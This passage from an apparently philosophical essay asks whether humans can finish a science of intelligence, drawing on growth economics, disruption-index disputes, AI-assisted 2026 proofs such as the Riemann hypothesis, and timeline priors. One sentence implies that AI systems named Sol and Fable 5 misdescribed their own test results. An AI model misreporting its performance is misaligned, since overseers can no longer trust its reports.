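Thorstad argues that supporters of the idea of an intelligence explosion have not justified their assumptions about growth. An explosion requires growth to stay very fast while machine intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, the same increase would take twenty years. Supporters therefore often assume hyperbolic growth, which speeds up so sharply that it would become infinite at a definite date. In one of Bostrom's models, that date comes after 18 months.

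Many quantities grow like this for a while and then slow down. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion.

Thorstad also compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. After adjusting for inflation, drug companies got more than 40 new approved drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He sees no reason to expect improving AI to be an exception.

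He was writing before there was any evidence of acceleration. The evidence from two companies over about a year now partly meets his demand, but it cannot show that the acceleration will last. Cotra's model includes his point about fishing. Each discovery makes the next one harder, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace.

But rejecting premise 3 does not require an explosion. Thorstad disputes that machines will improve at an ever-increasing speed until they are far beyond any human. To build AGI, people and machines only have to bring AI to the human level, and they could do it at a steady or even a falling pace as long as the steps don't shrink too quickly. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence. His objection, though strong against Good's explosion, is therefore much weaker against the staged route.

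### A theory that no human understands

If machines find the laws of intelligence but no human can follow them, whether the science is finished depends on what science is for. If the aim is for people to understand the world, the science would be unfinished, perhaps permanently. It would be complete if the aim is to have theories that make correct predictions and can guide construction, though people would then be using it without understanding it, as most passengers use an aeroplane.

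Whether machines can finish the science is a less hypothetical question than it used to be. In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that human researchers no longer necessarily supply the main knowledge and creative ideas behind a discovery, and that it is becoming harder to say whether an AI system is a tool, a collaborator or the discoverer. He also lists opacity among these systems' shortcomings.

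People might still have representational access to such a theory as Boudry and colleagues define it, because their definition allows tools and an AI system is a tool. But in their example of the Higgs boson, a group of physicists understood the discovery between them. Here, the humans in the group could pool everything they knew and still not understand the theory. It seems more natural to say that premise 2 would be true and premise 3 false.

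For building AGI, the difference would hardly matter. The machine would have to turn its theory into a design, someone would have to run it, and tests would have to show that it worked. None of this requires a person to understand the theory. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He said that finding the two factors had taken him three years of Sundays, but anyone who can do long multiplication can check them in an afternoon without knowing how he found them.

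AGI has no single check like this, because nobody can test a machine on every intellectual task. People would have to judge it on a wide sample of unfamiliar tasks, as they judge one another. They would also have to run the tests themselves, given how Sol and Fable 5 described their own results.

Investors might well refuse to fund a design that cost a hundred billion dollars to train if nobody could follow the machine's reasons for recommending it. The machine could then propose smaller versions and predict their performance before anyone trained them. If enough of these predictions came true, people would have the same kind of reason to trust the machine's theory as they have to trust quantum mechanics.

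## What keeps hard problems unsolved and what has freed them

The long failure to explain intelligence may have causes other than the limits of the human mind. Research also stalls when nobody has the right instrument, enough computing power or enough data, and such shortages can end abruptly. Even when the missing piece is an idea, it may be one that people could easily understand but have not found. An idea is closed to humans in McGinn's sense only if they could not grasp it even after someone, or something, had shown it to them.

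### The chemistry of the stars

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people could learn the shapes, distances, sizes and movements of the stars but would never be able to study their chemical composition. Chemists of his time analysed a substance by handling it, and nobody could get a sample of a star.

About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen worked out how to do it with a prism. Each element, when hot, gives off light at its own set of wavelengths, and a cooler gas of the same element absorbs light at those wavelengths. Sodium in a flame produces two bright yellow lines, at 589.0 and 589.6 nanometres. Sunlight has dark lines in the same two places, so the Sun's outer layers must contain sodium. In 1868 astronomers saw a yellow line in the Sun's light that matched no known element. They named the element helium, and chemists did not isolate it on Earth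 until 1895.

The mathematician David Hilbert used this case in a 1930 lecture, and *Visibilism and Visibility Theory* (Bjørdal, 2026) reprints the passage in German. Hilbert thought Comte had failed to find an unsolvable problem because there are none. One bad prediction cannot establish that every problem is solvable, and Turing's 1936 result about the halting problem counted against that claim.

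Comte was right that people could only look at the stars, but he badly underestimated what they could learn by looking. McGinn's claim that observing the brain can never explain consciousness could be wrong in the same way.

The missing instrument also explains only part of the delay. Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped more than 500 dark lines in sunlight two decades before Comte wrote, but nobody knew what they meant. This crucial evidence had been in print for over forty years when Kirchhoff and Bunsen compared the lines with the light of pure substances. They could do so because Bunsen had a new gas burner whose flame has almost no colour of its own.

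### Neural networks before 2012

AI research has also had long stalls. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a machine that learns to sort inputs into two groups. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant *b*, and outputs yes if the total is above zero. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single layer of perceptrons cannot perform some very simple tasks.

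The standard example is XOR, where the machine should answer yes if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, give the proof. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ would have to satisfy four conditions:

- For inputs 0 and 0, *b* < 0.
- For inputs 1 and 0, *w*₁ + *b* > 0.
- For inputs 0 and 1, *w*₂ + *b* > 0.
- For inputs 1 and 1, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* < 0.

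Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* is greater than −*b*. Since −*b* is positive, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* must be positive too, which contradicts the last condition. A single layer can get at most three of the four cases right.

A network with an extra layer can compute XOR. One unit outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, another outputs 1 only if both are, and subtracting the second output from the first gives XOR. The hard part was getting a network with several layers to learn its weights from examples. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that this training problem is NP-complete even for a network with just two units between input and output. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar point out that this result is about the worst case and does not imply that the training problems people meet in practice are hard.

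Backpropagation, the method that made such training practical, applies the chain rule, which was already about three hundred years old. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying algorithm in 1970, and Paul Werbos suggested using it for learning in 1974. The idea was well within human reach, but hardly anyone noticed it until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on it in 1986.

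Networks with many layers still trained badly. Their units often used a function whose slope never exceeds ¼, so with weights of about 1, the training signal could shrink by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million, as it passed back through ten layers. Researchers eventually switched to functions without this defect. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a network on 1.2 million labelled photographs in about six days, using two graphics cards. In the ImageNet contest, the network's top five guesses missed the right label 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

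That training run took around 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The fastest computer of 1969 could do roughly ten million a second, so it would have needed about 1,600 years. In 1990, people lacked a few of the ideas needed to build a machine that could recognise a dog, but they also lacked a million labelled photographs and a computer that could process them. It would have been easy at the time to conclude that they just weren't clever enough.

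Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar claim that formal limits made the leading AI methods fragile, not that theorems caused the "AI winters", the periods when funding and confidence collapsed. Economics, hardware and the habits of research communities all contributed to those collapses. The claim about fragility seems right, but the limits were those of particular machines, not of the people designing them.

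### Three conjectures that fell to AI

Mathematicians need little equipment and no data, so when one of their problems stays open for decades, a limit on human thinking is a more plausible explanation than a lack of equipment or data. AI solved several such problems in 2026.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with a spacing of 1, most points have four others at distance 1, which gives about 2*n* pairs. With a spacing of one fifth, because 3² + 4² = 5², most points have twelve others at distance 1, which gives about 6*n* pairs. Well-chosen finer grids give even more, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement beats them by much.

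In May, an internal OpenAI model found the missing arrangement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026), nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, so people could follow it once they had it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, observed that the model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans".

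The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps that move points by polynomial formulas. For example, the map (*x*, *y*) → (*x* + *y*², *y*) shears the plane without changing areas, and another polynomial map, (*u*, *v*) → (*u* − *v*², *v*), undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how a map changes small areas or volumes. The conjecture says that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map will undo the original.

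By July Anthropic's model Fable had helped to find a counterexample in three dimensions. Anyone can check it by calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that it is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. A map in three dimensions with polynomials of degree 5 or less has 168 coefficients. Even if each coefficient can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3¹⁶⁸ such maps, or about 10⁸⁰, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

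It is harder to name a single missing step for the local smoothing conjecture of 1991. A wave can focus very sharply at one instant, and the conjecture limits how sharply it can focus on average over a stretch of time. OpenAI's models proved it on 18 October, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The result implies, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room it takes to turn a needle. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before. They were evidently still making progress on these problems, so the limit they faced looks much more like a soft one than a hard one.

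In all three cases people had already posed the question and knew a lot of relevant mathematics. Gowers himself had a similar experience. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Pro twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. AI's earlier help with Erdős's lesser-known problems was more modest. Scientific American describes most of it as improved literature search, with some new proofs that combined existing theorems. Swanson used the same approach on a smaller scale in his work on fish oil.

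People can invent the tools a problem requires. Andrew Wiles, for example, had to develop numerous new ones to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Physics World. A defender of closure could still object that some problems need a new concept and not just a cleverer search, but a better test of that objection would be a famous problem on which people had used every tool they could think of.

### The Riemann hypothesis

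In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis that would set the best possible limit on irregularities in the distribution of prime numbers. A standard formula predicts 78,628 primes below a million, and there are 78,498. The hypothesis is true if and only if the formula's error in counting the primes up to *x* is less than √*x* ln *x* ÷ (8π) for every *x* from 2,657 upwards. For a million, that limit is about 550.

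*The Riemann Hypothesis* (Connes, 2026) surveyed 165 years of approaches to the problem in February. Claude also failed to solve it earlier in the year, though Anthropic reported that the attempt produced a related result. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with Claude.

The missing step was a substitute for a trick that works on a simpler version of the hypothesis. The trick, which Sergei Stepanov found in 1969, limits how many solutions certain equations can have by constructing a polynomial that vanishes several times over at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 that vanishes ten times at each solution allows at most 100 solutions. But whether a polynomial vanishes repeatedly depends on its derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative. The new proof gets a similar effect from a chain of "theta lifts",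 operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Alpöge saw that the approach might carry over, and Claude proposed making the chain about √*X* links long to deal with primes up to *X*, which means about a thousand links for primes up to a million.

Most of the ideas in the argument therefore came from human mathematicians. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Very few people could learn all of that in a career, and Alpöge had little experience with some of it. This looks like an example of the burden of knowledge. Unlike other recent AI results, this one seems to have needed Alpöge's expertise, according to Quanta Magazine.

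We don't yet know whether people can follow the proof. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves that exact statement, and that several independent checkers accept it.

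None of this explained why the Riemann hypothesis is true, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard remarked in an interview quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026). One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person". Alpöge had said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. Reading that many pages would still take 48 years at five pages a day, 250 days a year.

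But the proof soon became much shorter. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that on 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of several AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to one main inequality, and that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation on 2 December that leaves out one essential bound. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

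If people fill in those gaps, the Riemann hypothesis will have been a problem whose proof they could understand but failed to find for 167 years. If they never do, defenders of closure will have a much better example than any they have now. Two weeks is far too short to tell, but nobody has yet pointed to a concept in the proof that humans seem unable to form.

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results from the same week by how well people have "digested" them. A result about idealised fluids comes first because it has a readable proof, and the result on the Riemann hypothesis comes last. Tao (2026) had warned in September that an AI solution can spoil a problem as a source of further advances. Mathematicians often value a hard problem for the theories they develop while trying to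 solve it, so a proof nobody understands could give them the answer without any new theory.

### P versus NP

AI had not settled P versus NP by early December 2026. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Checking a completed sudoku is easy, but completing a very large one may require an enormous search. Nearly all experts believe the answer is no, written P ≠ NP. *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*, which Quanta Magazine published that month, still described the question as open.

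Experts know a good deal about why the P versus NP problem is hard. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay proved that no argument can settle it if the same argument would also work for computers with access to an "oracle", an imaginary device that instantly answers some class of questions. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich ruled out another large family of arguments, assuming that secure cryptography is possible. These theorems limit methods of proof, so they apply to machines as much as to people.

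Aaronson wrote on his blog on 25 November, after a week of AI results in the field, that he now feels "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. His fellow theorist Lance Fortnow sees no good approach, and in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026) he stands by his old prediction that he "won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". If Aaronson is right, P versus NP will join the problems that only needed a better search. It will be a poor example of a specifically human limit if Fortnow is right, because machines will have failed to solve it too.

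### How long conjectures stay open

Knowing how long similar problems usually stay open helps in judging whether one has been open suspiciously long. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, written by Bergal for AI Impacts, describes a list of conjectures that the group took from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020, with the dates when mathematicians posed and resolved them. Leaving out the unresolved conjectures would underestimate how long conjectures stay open, so the group used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. For example, if ten conjectures are still open 50 years after they were posed and one is resolved within the next year, the method multiplies the estimated share still open by 9/10.

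The results fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. On this curve, a conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being resolved each year, however old it is. The table applies the curve to the four conjectures above.

| Conjecture | Posed | Years open by 2026 | Share expected to last that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing | 1991 | 35 | 81% |
| Unit distance | 1946 | 80 | 62% |
| Jacobian | 1939 | 87 | 60% |
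| Riemann | 1859 | 167 | 37% |

By this standard, none of these problems had been open for unusually long. More than a third of remembered conjectures would stay open longer than the Riemann hypothesis has so far, so a century and a half of failure is weak evidence that a problem is beyond human minds.

If a sizeable share of conjectures were permanently beyond people, the curve should flatten out above zero. It shows no clear sign of this, but Bergal warns that there are few data points at the far end, where any flattening would appear. The data may also be biased, because people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, and very hard conjectures may become famous because they are hard.

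At a rate of 0.6% a year, about six of every hundred open conjectures would be resolved in a decade. Four very well-known ones were resolved between May and November 2026. Human minds did not change during those months, but the machines searching alongside them did, which suggests that a shortage of search capacity had caused much of the delay.

### Selected problems and cheap checks

Solved problems are a biased sample for judging what people can solve. Writers retell the story of Comte because he was wrong, and Boudry and colleagues likewise gave their alien anthropologists a subject that humans had since mastered. The same bias affects AI's successes. Torres reports that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many problems the models attempted.

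The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says people named it in advance more often than any other problem as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He adds that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

Another reason for caution is that mathematicians can check answers very easily. Once Sernau's shorter proof existed, a computer at Rubinstein's university took five hours to run it through six checking programs. The checkers can have faults of their own, and in 2026 AI models became good at finding them. Breitner responded by writing a checker that has a formal proof of its own correctness, which he describes in *Riemann con leche* (2026). With tests this reliable, a model can try a huge number of ideas and discard the wrong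 ones with little effort.

People can also use AI to check each other's work. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page human-written draft that attempted to prove the same hypothesis. Torres notes that readers using AI models had reported problems in it within about eight hours. Scholze and Stix had needed nearly six years to identify the step they rejected in Mochizuki's papers.

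A science of intelligence has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to anything that people can test definitively, including making AI better at improving AI. That is plausible for a recipe for building AI, because engineers can train a system and measure what it does, though each test may be very expensive. A general theory of intelligence is harder to test, because it could correctly predict the behaviour of every small model and still fail for a larger one, and no program could certify in advance that it won't.

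## When slower progress means delay and when it means never

Research is slowing down by several measures, and a defender of premise 2 (that humans cannot discover the laws AGI requires) could take this as a sign that some sciences will never be finished. Whether that follows depends on how fast research gets harder and how much effort people will ever put in.

### More researchers for the same growth

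Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The doubling stayed regular for nearly half a century, but *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as a growth rate divided by the number of researchers who produce that growth. For the whole US economy, the paper uses growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital don't explain. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the earnings of highly educated workers. Between the 1930s and the early 2000s, that number rose by a factor of 23 and research productivity fell by a factor of 41, halving every 13 years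 on average. Most of the fall reflects the extra researchers, since growth itself dropped by a little under half.

Medicine shows a similar trend, although research in a field can get easier before it gets harder. Research productivity on cancer rose in the decade before the mid-1980s. At that point, the gain in breast cancer survival was about 16 years of life per 100,000 people for each clinical trial, but by 2006 it was less than one year.

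Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder" in the title of Bloom and colleagues' paper. After 25 doublings, chips are about 33 million times as dense as they were, so the next doubling adds 33 million times as many transistors as the first did. It would be odd if that didn't take more researchers. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, saying that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The objection matters here because AGI, if it is possible, requires some fixed amount of progress, so researchers could reach it without sustaining any particular growth rate.

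Newer work also questions whether ideas have become scarce. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) examined 45 years of patents by US firms and found that patents per unit of research input had increased. Patenting doesn't explain why firms' growth has slowed. This is reassuring only if a patent still represents as much of an idea as it used to.

Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *The Life Cycle of Ideas*, sorted 300,000 economics articles into 90 topics. A typical topic grew, peaked and declined, as one would expect if researchers took the easy results first, but new topics kept replacing the old ones and total output kept growing. Output doesn't measure insight, though, and the number of authors grew faster than the number of papers, at 4.7% a year compared with 3.2%. Aghion and colleagues suggest that this gap is partly due to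 economists now publishing more of their work in other journals.

### Are papers less disruptive?

A separate dispute is about the kind of research people produce. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents on the CD index. The idea is that if a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors will cite it without citing the work it built on. The score is

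CD = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*),

where *F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both, and *R* the number that cite only the references. If *F* = 6, *B* = 2 and *R* = 12 in the five years after publication, the score is 4/20 = 0.2. The highest possible score is 1. Average scores had fallen for decades.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, noticed that *B* and *R* are zero for a paper with no recorded references, so it scores exactly 1 if anyone cites it. A bug in the plotting software had hidden these papers from the original graphs. When they removed everything that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They looked up 100 of the papers with no recorded references and found that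 93 did have references, which the database had missed.

Missing references could lower the average score without any change in science. Suppose that 10% of old papers wrongly score 1 because their references are missing, and all other papers average zero, so the average is 0.10. If better record-keeping cuts the errors to 2%, the average falls to 0.02.

Park and his co-authors replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025). Using the critics' statistical model, they still found a decline in disruptiveness, nearly as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. They also found that a fifth of the critics' sample was not research. It included editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which had no references to begin with, so the database had not lost any.

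Nature published both sides on 12 August 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. By then the critics had softened their title to "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption" (Vrije Universiteit Brussel, 2026). Their university's publicity piece, *VUB research reshapes the global debate on scientific innovation*, makes the stronger claim that almost the entire decline disappears.

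Even a real decline in the index might not be good evidence that science is slowing. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that scores fall simply because people publish more. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, used another study's data to rank countries by their share of papers with positive scores. Iraq came first with 57.5% and Nigeria second with 56%, while China had 26.9%. Few people would accept this as a ranking of scientific breakthroughs. Larrègue and Gingras think the index may partly reflect local citation habits, such as replacing international references with national ones.

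Those who think the decline is real can reply with evidence that doesn't use citations. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are among the co-authors, so this is not an independent review. Some of the studies analyse the wording of patents, and others compare mobile phones or Japanese woodblock prints. But a decline that also appears in woodblock prints may reflect how any tradition matures more than the difficulty of science.

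One study of 41 million papers found that the share with positive disruption scores fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of *highly* disruptive papers stayed about the same. If the index measures anything relevant, the steady number matters most, because it means that each breakthrough now takes more research but breakthroughs arrive as often as before.

### Crowded fields

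Discoveries may be taking more effort partly because there are more researchers. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. They found that in fields that publish more papers, citations go disproportionately to already famous work, and the list of most-cited papers hardly changes from year to year.

Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Overloaded readers and reviewers make sense of a new paper by relating it to well-known ones, so authors avoid ideas that don't fit. New ideas also compete for attention, so none can spread gradually through the field. They compare this to a sandpile. If grains fall slowly, a single grain can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall too fast, many small slides interfere with one another.

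By their estimate, 49% of papers are disruptive in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, and 13% in one that publishes 100,000. The share of papers in the top 5% by disruption score falls from 8.8% to 0.6%, which means 88 such papers a year in the smaller field and 600 in the larger one. A field that publishes a hundred times as many papers therefore produces only about seven times as many highly disruptive ones.

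These results rely on much the same disputed index, and Chu and Evans say they cannot rule out other causes. If they are right, the problem is relevant to AGI, since artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest fields in their data. People could also reduce this problem by changing how they publish and reward research, which would not ease a limit in the human brain.

### The idea-production equation

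Growth economists describe rising difficulty with an equation, which Bloom and colleagues write as

*Ȧ*/*A* = α*A*<sup>−β</sup>*S*.

- *A* is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip.
- *Ȧ* is how much *A* increases per year, so *Ȧ*/*A* is its growth rate.
- *S* is the number of researchers.
- α is a constant that sets how productive researchers are to begin with.
- β measures how quickly research gets harder as *A* rises.

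If β is 0, research never gets harder, and a fixed number of researchers can keep growth going at the same rate for ever. If β is 1, each doubling of *A* halves what a researcher adds to the growth rate. (Burden of knowledge is one possible reason for a positive β.)

For growth to stay steady, *S* has to rise as fast as *A*<sup>β</sup>, or β times as fast as *A*. The growth rate of technology is therefore the growth rate of research effort divided by β. Chip density grew by 35% a year while research productivity fell by about 7% a year, so β for chips is 7/35, or 0.2. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is 3.4 for the US economy. Chips had the smallest rise in difficulty for a given amount of progress of the cases they compared, except for one measure of cotton yields on which research had become easier. Research productivity on chips still fell quickly because companies kept adding researchers.

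The size of β matters a great deal if the number of researchers stops growing. Solving the equation for constant *S* gives

(*A*/*A*₀)<sup>β</sup> = 1 + β*g*₀*t*,

where *A*₀ and *g*₀ are the starting level and growth rate, and *t* is the time in years. With the chip figures, the first doubling takes 2.1 years and the next one 2.4. With β = 3.4 and a starting growth rate of 1.5%, the first doubling takes about 187 years and the next one almost 2,000. Yet *A* never stops rising in either case.

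If researchers get in one another's way, doubling their number less than doubles their output. When Bloom and colleagues allow for this by replacing *S* with *S*<sup>0.75</sup>, research productivity in the whole economy halves every 17 years instead of every 13.

There is good evidence that β is positive, which supports a soft limit. This evidence can't rule out that there is also a hard limit, because the equation assumes there isn't one. Suppose *A* had a ceiling, and growth slowed in proportion to the share of the distance to it that researchers had covered. A tenth of the way up, growth would be only 10% slower than without a ceiling, and nobody could detect that in such noisy data.

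### Ten insights or twenty

To see how difficulty and effort combine, suppose that AGI needs a series of insights, that the first takes one year of research at the present level of effort, and that each later one takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. The equation above produces this pattern if every insight raises *A* by the same percentage. That percentage is about 13% with the economy's β, but with the β for chips, each insight would have to raise *A* more than sevenfold.

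Ten insights cost

1 + 1.5 + 1.5² + … + 1.5⁹ = (1.5¹⁰ − 1)/0.5 ≈ 113

years of present effort, and the tenth alone accounts for 38 of them. Twenty cost about 6,650.

If effort grows continuously at a rate *g*, the total after *T* years is (e<sup>*gT*</sup> − 1)/*g*. Setting this equal to the effort required, *C*, gives *T* = ln(1 + *gC*)/*g*. At 5% growth, ten insights would take ln(6.67)/0.05, or about 38 years.

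| Research effort | Ten insights | Twenty insights |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 113 years | About 6,650 years |
| Growing 5% a year | 38 years | 116 years |
| Shrinking 1% a year | Never | Never |

If effort stays constant, the second ten insights take almost 60 times as long as the first ten. If effort grows, they take about twice as long, because effort keeps pace with the difficulty and the wait for each new insight settles at around eight years.

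Research effort can't grow by 5% a year indefinitely. After 116 years it would be 333 times its present level. About one person in a thousand is a researcher today, so if all of science grew at this rate, a third of humanity would have to do research. A single field could grow that much by drawing people from others, and AI that does research would add effort without adding people.

In the last row, the tenth insight never arrives. If effort shrinks by 1% a year, total effort adds up to 1/0.01 = 100 years' worth at the initial rate. The ninth insight arrives after about 138 years, when only 25 years' worth of effort remains, and the tenth requires 38.

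The outcome is sensitive to small changes in how effort declines. If effort shrinks by 0.8% a year instead, the total is 125 years' worth, and the tenth insight arrives after about 296 years. If effort shrinks by 1% a year but stops falling at half its present level, the tenth insight arrives after about 196 years.

Rising difficulty alone therefore does not make AGI unattainable. However steeply the difficulty rises, each insight still requires a finite amount of effort, so effort that accumulates without limit will eventually be enough. AGI is unattainable only if some step is impossible with any amount of effort, which is a hard limit, or if all future effort adds up to less than the insights require.

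### What could bound the total

Population decline is the most gradual way for research effort to run out. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s. If birth rates then stay low, each generation will be smaller than the last. The economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, calls this outcome an "Empty Planet", where knowledge stops growing as the population dwindles. If technology starts out growing by 1.5% a year and the number of researchers shrinks by 1% a year, the economy's β implies that technology would never exceed 1.7 times its present level.

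But the number of researchers doesn't have to fall with the population. Increasing the share of people who do research from one in a thousand to ten in a thousand would offset 230 years of population decline at 1% a year. Birth rates could also recover, and few people would trust a forecast of them for the year 2300.

Funding can disappear much faster, as it did in the AI winters, but it came back each time. Losing it limits how much is ever discovered only if nobody restores it, and some promising result would always give people a reason to. Wigner's worry that science might become too complicated to attract young people is more serious, because the discouragement could grow with the subject.

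A ban would have to be permanent and effective everywhere to prevent AGI forever. One that stopped all research for 50 years and then lapsed would delay AGI by roughly 50 years. If a permanent ban succeeded, AGI would be absent because people had decided against building it, whether or not they were intelligent enough to do so.

Suppose that each year there is a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that ends research for good. Research then has an 89% chance of lasting the 113 years that ten insights take at constant effort, but only about a 1 in 770 chance of lasting 6,650 years. If progress is slow enough, the work is therefore likely never to be finished, even if no step is impossible. In *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, the physicist Hossenfelder (2010) writes that some problems may have to be solved in time for civilisation to survive. If people are too slow to solve one of those, they may lose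 the chance to solve anything else.

Hossenfelder also argues that a long lack of progress can never prove that progress is impossible, because the missing piece may be knowledge or data that nobody has yet. Progress does become impossible if people stop trying, and a mistaken belief that they cannot succeed could make them stop.

### A problem of unknown difficulty

Nobody knows how many insights AGI still needs or what it will take to find them. One way to estimate the odds of building AGI is to treat each year of AI research as a failed attempt. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) begins by applying Laplace's rule of succession to those years, a rule Wolpert applied to species.

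He counts 64 years of failure between 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, and the start of 2020. Under Laplace's rule, after *n* failures the chance that the next *m* attempts also fail is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). For 16 more years, that chance is 65/81, or about 80%, which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson considers this estimate too high, because Laplace's rule starts from even odds. In 1956 it would have given researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. He therefore lets the user choose the chance of success in the first year, and he favours values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. He bases these on how often comparable things have happened, such as a serious scientific field achieving an ambitious but feasible technology. (His middle value, 1 in 300, is about half the yearly rate at which mathematicians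 have resolved well-known conjectures.)

In the simplest version of Davidson's model, if the chance of AGI in the first year is 1/*X*, the chance in the year after *n* failed years is 1/(*X* + *n*). With *X* = 300, the chance in 2020 was 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 4%. Davidson also tried measuring attempts by researchers' working time or by computing power. Both were growing fast, so the years to 2036 contained many more attempts, and the estimate rose to 8% using working time and 15% using computing power. His overall estimate was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

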